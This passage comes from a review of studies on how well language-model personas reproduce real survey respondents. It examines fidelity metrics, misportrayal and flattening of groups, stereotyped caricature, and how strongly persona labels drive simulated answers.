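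*A* = median of nEMD(*m*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ) / median of nEMD(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ),

adaptability = min(*A*, 1/*A*).

A model that halves the differences and one that doubles them both get 0.5.

Structure measures whether the right groups differ. It ranks all pairs of groups from most alike to most different, once by their real answers and once by the model's, and takes the correlation ρ between the two rankings:

structure = max(0, ρ).

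The Population Fidelity Score is the geometric mean of the three:

score = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3).

The geometric mean makes the whole score zero if any component is zero, whereas an ordinary average would let high accuracy make up for a structure score of zero.

da Silva and colleagues applied the framework to the data and prompts from a 2025 study of "machine bias" by Boelaert and colleagues. These cover four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The respondents came from five countries and formed up to 687 groups, each defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Counting each version of a model, each question and each way of collecting answers separately gave 164 combinations. (More than half of these involved models with extra training on German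 or Mexican survey answers, so they are far from 164 independent tests.)

The median accuracy was about 0.83, but the median structure was only about 0.06. Structure was the weakest component in 159 of the 164 combinations, and adaptability was the weakest in the other five. Even on accuracy, the simple baseline of giving every group the overall average matched or beat the model in 157 combinations, and the median combination's error was 1.56 times the baseline's. However, the baseline has an advantage because it uses the real survey results.

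Larger differences between groups were not necessarily the right ones. Of the 52 combinations with models that had no extra training and were not part of the original study, nine exaggerated these differences, and only one of the nine had a ρ above 0.1.

### A reversed model with the best score

The framework separates errors that a single accuracy measure would combine, but it can miss a serious error. Suppose a country has equal numbers of city, suburban and rural residents, and 70, 45 and 35 percent of them, respectively, support a new night bus service. Overall support is 50 percent. Three models invented for this report all get this average right. The first gives every group 50 percent. The second doubles each group's distance from the average, giving 90, 40 and 20 percent. The third reverses each group's difference from the average, giving 30, 55 and 65 percent.

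| Model | City, suburban, rural support (%) | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Score | City minus rural (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70, 45, 35 | | | | | +35 |
| Flat | 50, 50, 50 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 90, 40, 20 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.76 | +70 |
| Mirrored | 30, 55, 65 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | −35 |

The flat and doubled models both have an accuracy of 0.867, because each is wrong by 20, 5 and 15 points. In the doubled model, the distances between pairs of groups are 50, 70 and 20 points instead of the real 25, 35 and 10. The median distance is twice the real one, so adaptability is 0.5. The order of the pairs is unchanged, so structure is 1. The doubled model's score is therefore (0.867 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.76.

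In the mirrored model, rural residents want the buses and city residents oppose them. It gets the highest score, about 0.90, because the distances between its groups are exactly right. Adaptability and structure depend only on those distances, so they don't change when the groups swap positions. Only accuracy falls, and by too little to change which model scores highest.

Signed differences reveal the reversal. The mirrored model reverses all three differences between groups, so the ratio of modeled to actual difference is −1. The ratio is 2 for the doubled model, which reproduces the differences at twice their size, and 0 for the flat model, which misses them.

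da Silva and colleagues give an example of their own in which a model swaps only two of three groups. That changes which pairs are far apart, and structure drops to zero. They also tried a version of the score that turns negative when ρ is negative, but this would not help here because the mirrored model's ρ is +1. The flaw does not explain the poor results in their reanalysis, since it makes scores too high rather than too low. It does mean that a high score should be checked against signed differences before anyone relies on it.

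### Noisy answers and small groups

Surveys estimate a group's opinions less accurately for groups with fewer respondents. Suppose exactly half of the members of each of two groups support a policy, and a model predicts 50 percent for both. If a survey includes 1,000 members of one group and 50 of the other, its results will miss the true figure by an average of about 1.3 percentage points for the first group and 5.6 for the second. Judged against the survey, the model will appear about four times as inaccurate for the second group, even though its predictions for both are correct.

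This problem affects the Population Fidelity results. The 26,981 respondents were spread over 687 groups, an average of about 39 per group, and some groups had only 20. Two groups of 39 people with the same true opinion, evenly split on a yes-or-no question, will differ by about 9 points on average by chance. These chance differences also affect the ranking of pairs, and no model could predict them. They also make the real groups look more different than they are, so a perfect model could appear to compress the differences if researchers read its probabilities directly.

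da Silva and colleagues do not report how high a second human sample would score on structure, so it's hard to say how bad a median of 0.06 is. But noise cannot be the whole explanation. On religious attendance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a combined score of 0.726. Since accuracy and adaptability cannot exceed 1, its structure must have been at least 0.726³, or 0.38. At least on that question, there was a real pattern to find, and most of the models missed it.

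The best remedy is to use differences between people as the baseline, as Kumagae and Kaneko did when they divided by the distance between real respondents. Another is to estimate the sampling noise and subtract it, as *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* did to get its figures. For individual answers, researchers can ask the same people twice. If people repeat their answers only 80 percent of the time, a digital twin that matches 75 percent of those answers is doing very well.

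### Wording and order

The model's answers are unstable too. When Lee and Lai replaced "person" with "individual" in their prompts, only 7 of 72 comparisons between groups gave a result consistent with the original one, though they had expected about 60. This probably overstates the instability, because the intervals they used to judge consistency were implausibly narrow. For sports, the plausible ranges for White and Black names overlapped widely, at 0.64 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.75, yet the standardized difference between them had an interval of only 1.22 to 1.41. Even so, a difference between groups that depends on which synonym the prompt uses is weak evidence of how the model represents them.

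The order of a prompt can also affect the results, since models may favor an option because of its label or position. If a model tends to pick the first option, its answers for every group will shift toward that option, and the groups will look more alike. To address this, Kumagae and Kaneko randomly varied the instructions, the persona format, and the order of the questions and attributes. They also shuffled answer options that had no natural order.

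Results can depend on whether researchers read a model's probabilities or have it write out an answer. When da Silva and colleagues ranked 20 model versions by adaptability on the question about trust, the two methods' rankings correlated at only 0.50. One model may therefore seem to compress group differences more than another under only one of the methods.

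## Do language models portray a group as its own members would?

A survey with fixed options shows only part of how a model portrays people, because the researcher has written every possible answer. In free text, the model also has to supply the reasons, examples and tone. A simulated blind woman might pick the same option on immigration as a real blind woman, but talk mostly about her eyesight when asked to explain her choice.

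### Members, outsiders and four models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) test this most directly in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, including Black people, White women, non-binary people, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. For each identity, 100 members answered questions for themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four language models were told to speak from the perspective of such a person living in America, and also gave 100 answers per identity to each question.

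The four models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two small open models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Wizard Vicuna's developers had removed moralizing answers from its training data, so including it helped show whether a fault came from a company's efforts to make its chatbot inoffensive.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two more asked for political opinions on topics from a large election survey. The researchers considered seven topics, such as immigration, abortion and gun regulation, and chose the two on which people's answers depended most on the kind of identity being studied. They also set annotation tasks, which are labeling work that researchers often pay people to do. For example, participants of different races explained whether a message was toxic.

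For the question about life in America, the researchers compared the answers from each of the four models using six measures of distance, which gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' than to the members' in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. If the models' answers had been equally close to both groups', fewer than one such result in 24 comparisons would be expected by chance.

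The six measures all score the same answers to the same question, so the 24 results do not come from 24 separate experiments. The counts mainly show that the result doesn't depend on one model or one way of measuring distance. Only three of the 16 identities stand out in the counts, and one of them is the racial majority, so low status alone cannot explain misportrayal.

The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models again did badly on non-binary people (32 of 48) and people with impaired vision (27), and this time also on Generation Z (27) and women (26). The count for White people was only 15. Whether a model misportrays a group therefore depends partly on what the researcher asks about.

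Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on the annotation tasks, but this doesn't show that the models portrayed the groups well. Identity made very little difference to how people or personas did these tasks, and when members and outsiders give nearly the same answers, a model's answers can't be much closer to one group's than to the other's. The finding does suggest that a persona's identity does less harm in this kind of work.

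GPT-4's answer about immigration as a person with impaired vision illustrates the counts. The simulated person mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" and traced their opinions to sounds, words and feelings instead. Most people's views on immigration have more to do with their politics, work and families than with their eyesight, but a sighted person might well imagine that blindness shapes a blind person's every opinion.

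### Where the outsider's view comes from

Online text rarely includes information about who wrote it, so a language model learns what tends to follow the words "a blind person" from passages that mention blindness, whether or not their writers are blind.

Suppose blind people have posted 1,000 comments about immigration, and only 10 of them mention that the writer is blind. Sighted people have written another 40 passages, in novels and magazine articles, in which a blind person talks about immigration. Sighted people therefore wrote 80 percent of the 50 passages that connect blindness with immigration. A model can learn what people think about immigration from the other 990 comments, but it can't learn from them that these are blind people's opinions. The 10 comments that mention blindness are also unusual, because their writers had some reason to bring it up. A model trained on this text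 would probably produce blind personas who keep mentioning that they are blind.

Wang and colleagues propose a similar explanation for White people. White Americans rarely mention their own race, because they tend to see it as the norm, so people of other races may write much of the text that calls somebody White. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are also often discussed by people who are neither. When the researchers gave a persona a typically Black name instead of the label "Black", its answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. This fits the explanation, because authors sign their texts with their names, which ties a name more closely than a label to what members of a group write themselves.

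The experiment has a weakness on the political questions. The members gave their own opinions, whereas the outsiders and the models were told to speak as a certain kind of person. Anyone told to speak as a blind person will be tempted to mention blindness, perhaps even someone who is blind. The models may therefore resemble the outsiders partly because both were playing a role. Researchers could test this by asking some blind participants to answer as "a person with impaired vision" rather than as themselves. The problem is smaller for the question about life in America, which directs everyone's attention to the identity, and the results for impaired vision and non-binary people also hold for that question.

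### Flattening

Wang and colleagues also measured flattening by comparing the variety in 100 answers from a model with that in 100 answers from members of the group. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly all of the four measures. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, such as five levels of how hard they made life in America sound, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three.

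That last figure may exaggerate the difference. The human participants placed their own answers on the five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, and a person may see a distinction in their own opinion that a reader would miss. The measures based on wording and on embeddings don't have this problem, and they also showed flattening.

The models' non-binary personas often described how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns. Some human participants also wrote about pronouns, but the pronouns they used and the difficulties they described varied. One identified as transmasculine and used both he/him and they/them. Another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

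Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training, which rewards a language model for predicting the most likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. The usual penalty during training is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 70 percent of a group's members would write "yes" next and 30 percent would write "no". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. If it gives "yes" 0.99 and "no" 0.01, its average penalty rises to 1.39. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares, so it discourages a model from ignoring the minority.

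The later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant is a more likely cause, because it can reward one good answer over a range of acceptable ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training made the two GPT models especially flat. But all four of their models, including Wizard Vicuna, had gone through some training of this sort, so the experiment cannot show how flat a raw model would have been.

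### Are some groups flattened more than others?

A model has homogeneity bias if it portrays some groups as more uniform than others, but not if it portrays all groups as equally uniform. The distinction matters because language models repeat themselves on nearly every subject. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews evidence of this in essays, stories and brainstorming. When a model's answers to an open question converge on a few ideas, the fault is called mode collapse.

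Even the general claim that different models think alike is hard to judge without a point of comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 models that other researchers had used to argue for it. Pairs of answers to the same prompt had a seemingly high similarity of at least about 0.7, but much of this came from the answers sharing a language, a topic, a rough length and a chatty tone. Two answers with quite different ideas would also share these.

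In July 2023, Lee and colleagues had ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, write texts of about 30 words about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They asked for 13 kinds of text, including biographies, social media profiles and horror stories, and for each kind they changed only the group named in the prompt. They collected 500 texts from each prompt, 52,000 in all, then used embeddings to compare every text with every other text from the same prompt.

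Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If similarity follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, or roughly 51 percent of the time. Most of this gender difference came from texts about Hispanic Americans, and there was none among texts about White Americans.

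The racial differences are modest, but Lee and colleagues found them with all seven embedding methods they tried. Text length probably explains little of the differences, since the texts averaged 27 words and few were much longer or shorter. The study's tiny margins of error are less trustworthy, because the researchers counted almost 13 million pairs as separate observations even though each text appears in 499 of them. They also assumed that the racial difference would be about the same in a horror story as in a social media profile.

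Lee and Lai found that the difference in variety between groups can vary widely with the subject. In their one-word completions, which can be compared without an encoder, GPT-4 named more varied means of commuting for people with typically Black names than for those with typically White names (0.40 against 0.13 on the probability of differentiation). For phone apps, its answers were less varied for Asian names than for White ones (0.45 against 0.65). Across all 18 activities, the average was 0.54 for Black names, 0.53 for Hispanic, 0.51 for White and 0.50 for Asian, so White names had no overall advantage.

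Changing a single word in the prompt altered most of these results, and larger changes did no less damage. Lee and Lai repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, and again with labels such as "Hispanic American" in place of names. Each time, only one of 72 comparisons matched the original result. (As with the one-word change, their narrow intervals make the disagreement look worse than it is.)

The gender difference was more consistent. When Lee and Lai used more general prompts that left the choice of activity open, GPT-4 gave men more varied answers than women in 17 comparisons. It did the same in all eight areas of a pilot study about things like cars, hobbies and favorite festivals. In the pilot, it also gave Black names more varied answers than White names. These results are nearly the reverse of those in the ChatGPT study, which found a clear difference by race and hardly any by gender.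 The two studies therefore don't support a general claim that models homogenize minorities or women.

One-word answers, such as which sport a man plays, are not affected by faults in the encoder, but they leave out most of what can make stories alike, including plot. Two of ChatGPT's stories about African American men open with "In a world divided by prejudice", and in both the hero overcomes stereotypes and inspires others to rise above their prejudices.

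Lee and Jeon had six models write stories about Black and White men and women. In five of the six, the stories about Black people were more alike. The models' uncertainty about the next word did not account for the difference. Dhingra cites the same work for the claim that text about minorities is more predictable, which is hard to reconcile with that result. A model can repeat a plot and still be uncertain about the next word, because choosing among ten synonyms can involve as much uncertainty as choosing among ten plots. ChatGPT, for example, described its two heroes with different verbs and virtues, saying that one "shattered" stereotypes and the other "defied" them.

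None of these comparisons shows how varied the real groups are, but Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Tale of Two Identities*. They asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, such as what their average day is like and which values guide their decisions. In May 2025, they put the same questions to personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. They then measured how much the answers within each racial group differed in meaning. The table gives their scores for personas whose prompts stated only a race. A higher score means more variety.

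| Group | Models | People | Models as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 88% |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 74% |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 60% |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 60% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 | 58% |

The models portrayed every group, including White people, as less varied than it was, and they understated the variety within the minority groups much more. The real groups were about equally varied, so the models were not reproducing a real difference between them.

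The scores seem too high for the published formula, which defines them as average distances between texts. For a group of 21 or more texts, such an average cannot exceed 1.05. The researchers may have doubled the averages, which would leave the percentages in the table unchanged. The human groups were also small, with 21 to 28 people each.

The human column helps show whether the encoder caused the gap between races in the models' texts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran both sets of texts through the same kind of encoder, and the human texts showed no large gap. However, the people in the study seldom wrote about their race, while the models did so constantly, so an encoder that places texts close together whenever they mention an ethnicity would still affect the models' texts more. Deleting words that name the group before comparing the texts, as Wang and colleagues did, would reduce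 this problem.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found less variety in the self-descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than in those of other racial and ethnic groups. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 study by Sethi and colleagues that found no significant linguistic bias in persona descriptions. On balance, a racial difference in longer texts appears real, but its size depends on the model, the subject and the measure, and nobody has fully separated it from the behavior of the encoders.

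### Caricature

A portrayal can also go wrong by dwelling on whatever sets a group apart. In September 2023, Meta introduced AI-run profiles on Instagram and Facebook, including one called Liv, presented as a Black queer mother of two. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stereotypically Yours* that Liv wrote about celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Critics called the profile a caricature, and Meta shut it down after it went viral in 2025. Nearly everything about Liv came from the same short list of distinguishing traits, though no single detail was absurd, since plenty of real women celebrate Juneteenth and like fried chicken.

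Cheng and colleagues developed a way to measure this idea in 2023. As Lee and Lai describe it, the method first finds the words that distinguish a group from the topic under discussion. For a blind person talking about immigration, "vision" and "hear" might belong to the group, and "visa" and "border" to the topic. These two sets of words define a line in embedding space, with the group at one end and the topic at the other. The closer a simulated answer lies to the group's end, the more it exaggerates what is distinctive about the group. Cheng and colleagues found that simulations of marginalized groups were more prone to caricature, and that general prompts produced more caricature than specific ones.

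Researchers also asked models to imagine being a member of a particular group and describe themselves. GPT-4 described Asian women as petite and delicate, Latina women as vibrant and curvaceous, and Black women as strong and resilient. The model dates from 2023, which is old for this field, but its descriptions showed that a stereotype can consist entirely of compliments.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found much the same in models about a year newer. Words such as "abuela", "salsa" and "roots" distinguished Hispanic personas from White ones, as did "kimchi" and "immigrant" for Asian personas and "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience" for Black personas. The White personas' most distinctive words included "White", "hiking", "town" and "husband". The human participants of every race wrote mostly about people, work, family and time. Adding a persona's age, sex, job, nationality and relationship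 status to the prompt did not remove the emphasis on race.

This emphasis is a plausible cause of homogeneity bias. If a model writes about heritage whenever the prompt names a minority, all its texts about that minority will share a subject. The White label triggers no comparable subject, so texts about White personas can cover different things, such as hiking or marriage. Homogeneity bias in longer texts may therefore be largely a side effect of caricature. That would also explain why the bias weakens in one-word answers about sports and commuting, where the prompt sets the same subject for every group.

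Some caricatures also affect the language and wording of the answer. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, models playing Hispanic personas replied in a language other than English up to 10.5 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other racial groups. In Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study, GPT-4 greeted a friend with phrases such as "Hey girl!" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man.

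*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared real social media posts by disabled people with simulated ones. The real posts were about 1,250 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as disabled, taken from a general disability forum and five forums on blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy and depression. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral each wrote 360 posts as people with the same conditions. "Community", "journey" and "inclusion" were typical of the models' posts, while "job", "school", "pain" and "doctor" were typical of the real ones. The models portrayed disabled people as campaigning and inspiring others, whereas the people on Reddit were often trying to find work or get a diagnosis.

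GPT-4o mini wrote 60 of its posts as a person with depression. A program trained to detect signs of depression found none in any of them, though it found moderate or severe signs in 47 percent of the Reddit posts, most of which came from forums about other conditions. The type of post explains part of this gap. Bombieri and colleagues asked the models for posts in which people introduce themselves, whereas many people visit a disability forum because something has gone wrong. People who are content with their lives may also post there less. But even for an introduction, a post that shows no sign of depression is hard to defend as a portrayal of a depressed person.

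### Do newer models do better?

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. The misportrayal counts come only from the four models that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested in July and August 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated their comparison of members, outsiders and models on a model released in 2026. Lee, Montgomery and Lai's effect sizes come from one version of GPT-3.5, and Lee and Lai's results come from GPT-3.5 and an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The studies that Narayanan Venkit and Bombieri led appeared in 2026 but used models from 2023 and 2024.

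Wang and colleagues expect the faults to persist for as long as developers train models to predict online text that doesn't identify its authors. The argument is stronger for misportrayal than for flattening. A larger model trained on the same passages about blind people would still learn mostly what sighted people wrote. It might get better at guessing an author's background from indirect clues, but that would help only if it used those guesses when a prompt names the group. Flattening depends more on how developers train the finished assistant, and they change that training with every release. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on text that records who wrote it.

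The best available evidence on newer models comes from questionnaires instead of free text. In a 2026 study, Wang, Shi and colleagues gave AI companions a race and a gender and had them fill in two standard psychological tests, one of aggression and one of submissive behavior. They tested the small models GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5-9B and Ministral-14B. Asian male personas scored higher on submissiveness than White male personas in all three. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored higher on aggression than White male personas in Qwen and Ministral, the two whose weights anyone can download. The prompts gave each persona's race but did not ask for any stereotypical trait.

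These differences closely follow old American stereotypes, so newer models still reproduce them. But the researchers compared the personas only with one another, not with men of each race who had taken the same tests. The results therefore show that a racial label moves the scores in a stereotypical direction, but not how far the scores are from those of real people, or whether the models' answers are closer to what outsiders imagine than to what members would say.

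Wang, Shi and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use AI companions and let them talk to a chatbot whose race and gender they chose. The participants disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes. Some disliked open references to race but still expected the chatbot to answer in a culturally distinctive way, and some were disappointed when a stereotype they expected did not appear. Researchers can avoid having to settle such disagreements by measuring only whether a model's answers resemble the range of answers that a group's members give. A model that does well on this measure can still disappoint users who expect a more distinctive portrayal.

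## How strongly does a group label determine what a simulated person says?

Suchecki and Florès use the term over-determination for cases where a persona's attributes determine its answers more strongly than the same attributes determine real people's answers. For example, blindness had too much influence on what GPT-4's blind persona said about immigration. Researchers can use ordinary survey questions to find out how often this happens, by checking whether a description of a person predicts simulated answers better than it predicts real people's answers.

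### Real people and their simulated counterparts

Suchecki and Florès drew 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each person to two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 of that person's survey answers. These gave the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how important it was to them to follow rules. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. Each person had answered the same 15 questions in the survey, so every simulated answer could be compared with a real one.

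Next, they fitted the same type of regression, a formula that predicts answers from the 31 attributes, to the people's answers and to each model's. If a simulated respondent behaves like a random person who fits the description, the description should predict the model's answers as well as it predicts the people's. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, scaled so that the human answers have a variance of 1.

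| Source | Variance the description predicts | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The description accounted for 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers varied more with the description alone (1.21) than people's answers varied in total. Interest in politics was an exception because GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89 percent of its personas, compared with a third of people, which left little variation for the description to predict.

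People also answer carelessly or change their minds, which makes them look less predictable than their opinions really are. But such noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the gap with GPT-5-mini. (Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the result hardly suits his commercial interests.)

Group labels account for only part of this. In GPT-5-mini, country and the nine personal facts explained 0.118 of the variance, almost the same as the 0.119 for people. The excess came entirely from personal values, which explained 0.351 of the variance, compared with 0.072 for people. Gemini overused both, with 0.308 for country and personal facts and 0.310 for values. A person's values are closer to information about the individual than to a group label, so GPT-5-mini's answers look more like a crude use of individual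 facts than like demographic stereotyping.

Both models' answers depended heavily on whichever line of the description was closest in meaning to the question. For example, country was the best predictor of whether real people felt personally responsible for reducing climate change. Caring about nature accounted for 25 percent of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with 62 percent in GPT-5-mini's. The order of the prompt may have contributed to this, because the values always came last, right before the question.

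### Opinions that fit together too well

If a model draws on the same few attributes for many questions, its answers to those questions will rise and fall together. The participation ratio measures this. For *n* questions, with *r*ᵢⱼ the correlation between the answers to questions *i* and *j*, it is

PR = *n*² / Σ *r*ᵢⱼ²,

summed over all *i* and *j*, including each question's correlation of 1 with itself. Fifteen unrelated questions give 225/15 = 15, and fifteen perfectly correlated ones give 225/225 = 1. The result is the effective number of dimensions along which respondents differ.

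Suchecki and Florès found 9.67 dimensions in people's answers, 5.03 in Gemini's and 5.31 in GPT-5-mini's. Under the formula, these figures imply a typical correlation between answers to two questions of about 0.20 among people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the models. The models answered each question in a separate prompt, so they could not have matched their answers to earlier ones. The extra correlation must come from the descriptions and from how the models used them.

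In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) found the same fault more widely and tied it more closely to demographics. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Constraint was substantially higher among the models' personas than among people, and it fell much more for the personas once they accounted for the personas' traits.

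Factors other than demographics therefore explain much of the connection between a real person's opinions, perhaps including their friends, their reading or their experiences. In the models, the traits in the prompt explain more of that connection. The personas also overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement and lacked some of the secondary ones. A real public includes devout churchgoers who want to legalize cannabis and atheists who oppose abortion, and a population divided too neatly along one dimension will have too few of either.

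Correlations may grow further when a model answers several questions in one go, because its earlier answers become part of the text it uses to predict later ones. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 171 pairs of opinion questions. The median correlation was 0.127 in the human data, 0.476 for Claude Opus 5, and between 0.64 and 0.70 for three open models. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) sensibly advises evaluators to count it as a failure when simulated data has a cleaner structure than human data.

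### Asking again and hiding attributes

Asking a model the same question several times recovers little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès put all 15 questions to 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas three times each. Any two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5 percent of the time. The variance between repeats was 0.098, only 12 percent of the 0.808 that the description leaves unexplained in people. A persona's random deviations also change with every repeat, whereas someone who distrusts strangers more than their description suggests will probably still distrust them next week.

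They also hid the three attributes that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. The variance predicted by the description fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230. (The 0.427 differs from the figure in the table because it comes from a new run with 1,000 personas.) Marking the three attributes as "not recorded" instead of deleting them gave 0.219, so the lost information mattered much more than the shorter prompt.

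The remaining attributes compensated for 14 to 19 percent of the loss. In an earlier run that hid only the most influential attribute, the second-ranked one became the best predictor for 13 of the 15 questions. Hiding three attributes also made the answers more uniform, raising the most common option's average share from 45 to 55 percent.

Suchecki and Florès object that the model answers as firmly as before, so its output doesn't show that information is missing. But more uniform answers are reasonable when the model has less information, as with the waiter's guesses about tourists. The prompt in this experiment also gave the model no way to express doubt, because it required one option and nothing else.

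### Swapping the profiles

In an ordinary silicon sample, the label in the prompt always matches the real person, so nobody can tell whether an answer reflects the label or the person. Wang, Shan and Ku separated the two using data from 1,000 members of a Pew panel who had answered questions about economic inequality in 2019, and 1,513 Americans from a 2023 survey on national identity. Every prompt contained eight of a respondent's answers to other questions. It also included either that respondent's own demographic record, a randomly chosen respondent's record, or no profile. For the Pew panel, they also tried records from census data and invented personas.

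In a hypothetical example of the swap, a town asks 100 renters and 100 homeowners whether to close the main street to cars. The researchers shuffle the profiles so that half of each group gets a profile from the other group, and a model predicts each person's support for the closure.

| Respondent is a | Profile shows a | Respondents | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | Renter | 50 | 72% |
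| Renter | Homeowner | 50 | 38% |
| Homeowner | Renter | 50 | 68% |
| Homeowner | Homeowner | 50 | 32% |

Without the shuffle, only the first and last rows would exist. They differ by 40 points, and if real renters and homeowners also differed by 40 points, the model would appear to understand both groups. With all four rows, the researchers can average the predictions by who the respondents really are or by the profile shown. Real renters average 55 percent and real homeowners 50, a difference of 5 points. Grouped by the profile shown, the averages are 70 and 35 percent, a difference of 35 points. Nearly all of the 40-point difference therefore comes from the label, a pattern Wang, Shan and Ku call label-following.

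The median model, out of eleven with downloadable weights, reproduced 36 percent of the real group differences in the Pew panel and 25 percent in the national identity survey when its predictions from shuffled profiles were grouped by the profile shown. When the same predictions were grouped by the respondents' own attributes, they reproduced only 12 percent in both. For example, Pew respondents with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. The median model's predictions differed by 51 points between these two income levels when grouped by the income in the profile, but by only 2 points when grouped by the respondents' actual income.

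However, a shuffled prompt can contradict itself, for instance by pairing a wealthy person's answers with a poor person's profile. A sensible forecaster who didn't know about the shuffle would give the profile some weight. Wang, Shan and Ku therefore ran the same test on a regression they had fitted to human answers. Its predictions also followed the label, but they depended more on the person's answers. When grouped by respondents' own attributes, they reproduced 27 percent of the Pew differences and 15 percent of the national identity ones. The models thus clearly underuse the person's answers in the Pew panel, but in the national identity survey their 12 percent is close to the regression's 15 percent.

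Models need the respondent's own record to reproduce differences between groups, but it has little advantage over other profiles for estimating what the whole population thinks. For population estimates, another person's record, a census record or an invented persona helped the median model about as much as the respondent's own, and none of them helped much. The models' estimates started 22 to 51 points away from the real results, and the respondent's own record brought the median model less than 1 point closer. For comparisons between groups, only the respondent's own record helped. In the Pew panel, it raised the share of group differences that were reproduced from 23 to 42 percent, while another person's record lowered it to 12 percent.

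### What the labels leave out

Even with the correct record, the median model's differences between groups were only about a fifth of their real size. Wang, Shan and Ku also divided the Pew questions into those about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and those about their attitudes, such as what the government should provide. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the group differences in circumstances but only 22 percent of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92 and 77 percent, so the respondents' answers contained the information that the models missed. This split was exploratory, but it makes sense because income predicts whether someone owns stocks much better than it predicts what they think causes inequality.

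The models most distorted differences in attitudes by religion and ethnic origin. In the median model, differences between religious groups disappeared, as did nearly all differences by ethnic origin in the national identity survey. Some models reversed the real differences. Catholics in the Pew panel were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models made atheists more likely to say this. Six models wrongly made Americans of Mexican origin less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American.

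In each of five model families, the larger of two versions reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences. GPT-6.1 Terra, a recent OpenAI model that the researchers tested only on the Pew panel, reproduced 58.5 percent, well below the regression's 82 percent.

A label can dominate an answer even when the differences between groups nearly disappear, yet the descriptions in Suchecki and Florès's experiment had too much influence. The way researchers collect answers probably explains part of this contrast. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent for renters and 45 percent for homeowners, averaging those probabilities, as Wang, Shan and Ku did, gives a difference of 10 points. Suchecki and Florès had the models pick one option. If a model always picks the more likely option, every simulated renter says yes and every simulated homeowner says no, a difference of 100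 points. In both cases, the difference comes entirely from the label.

### Five hundred earlier answers

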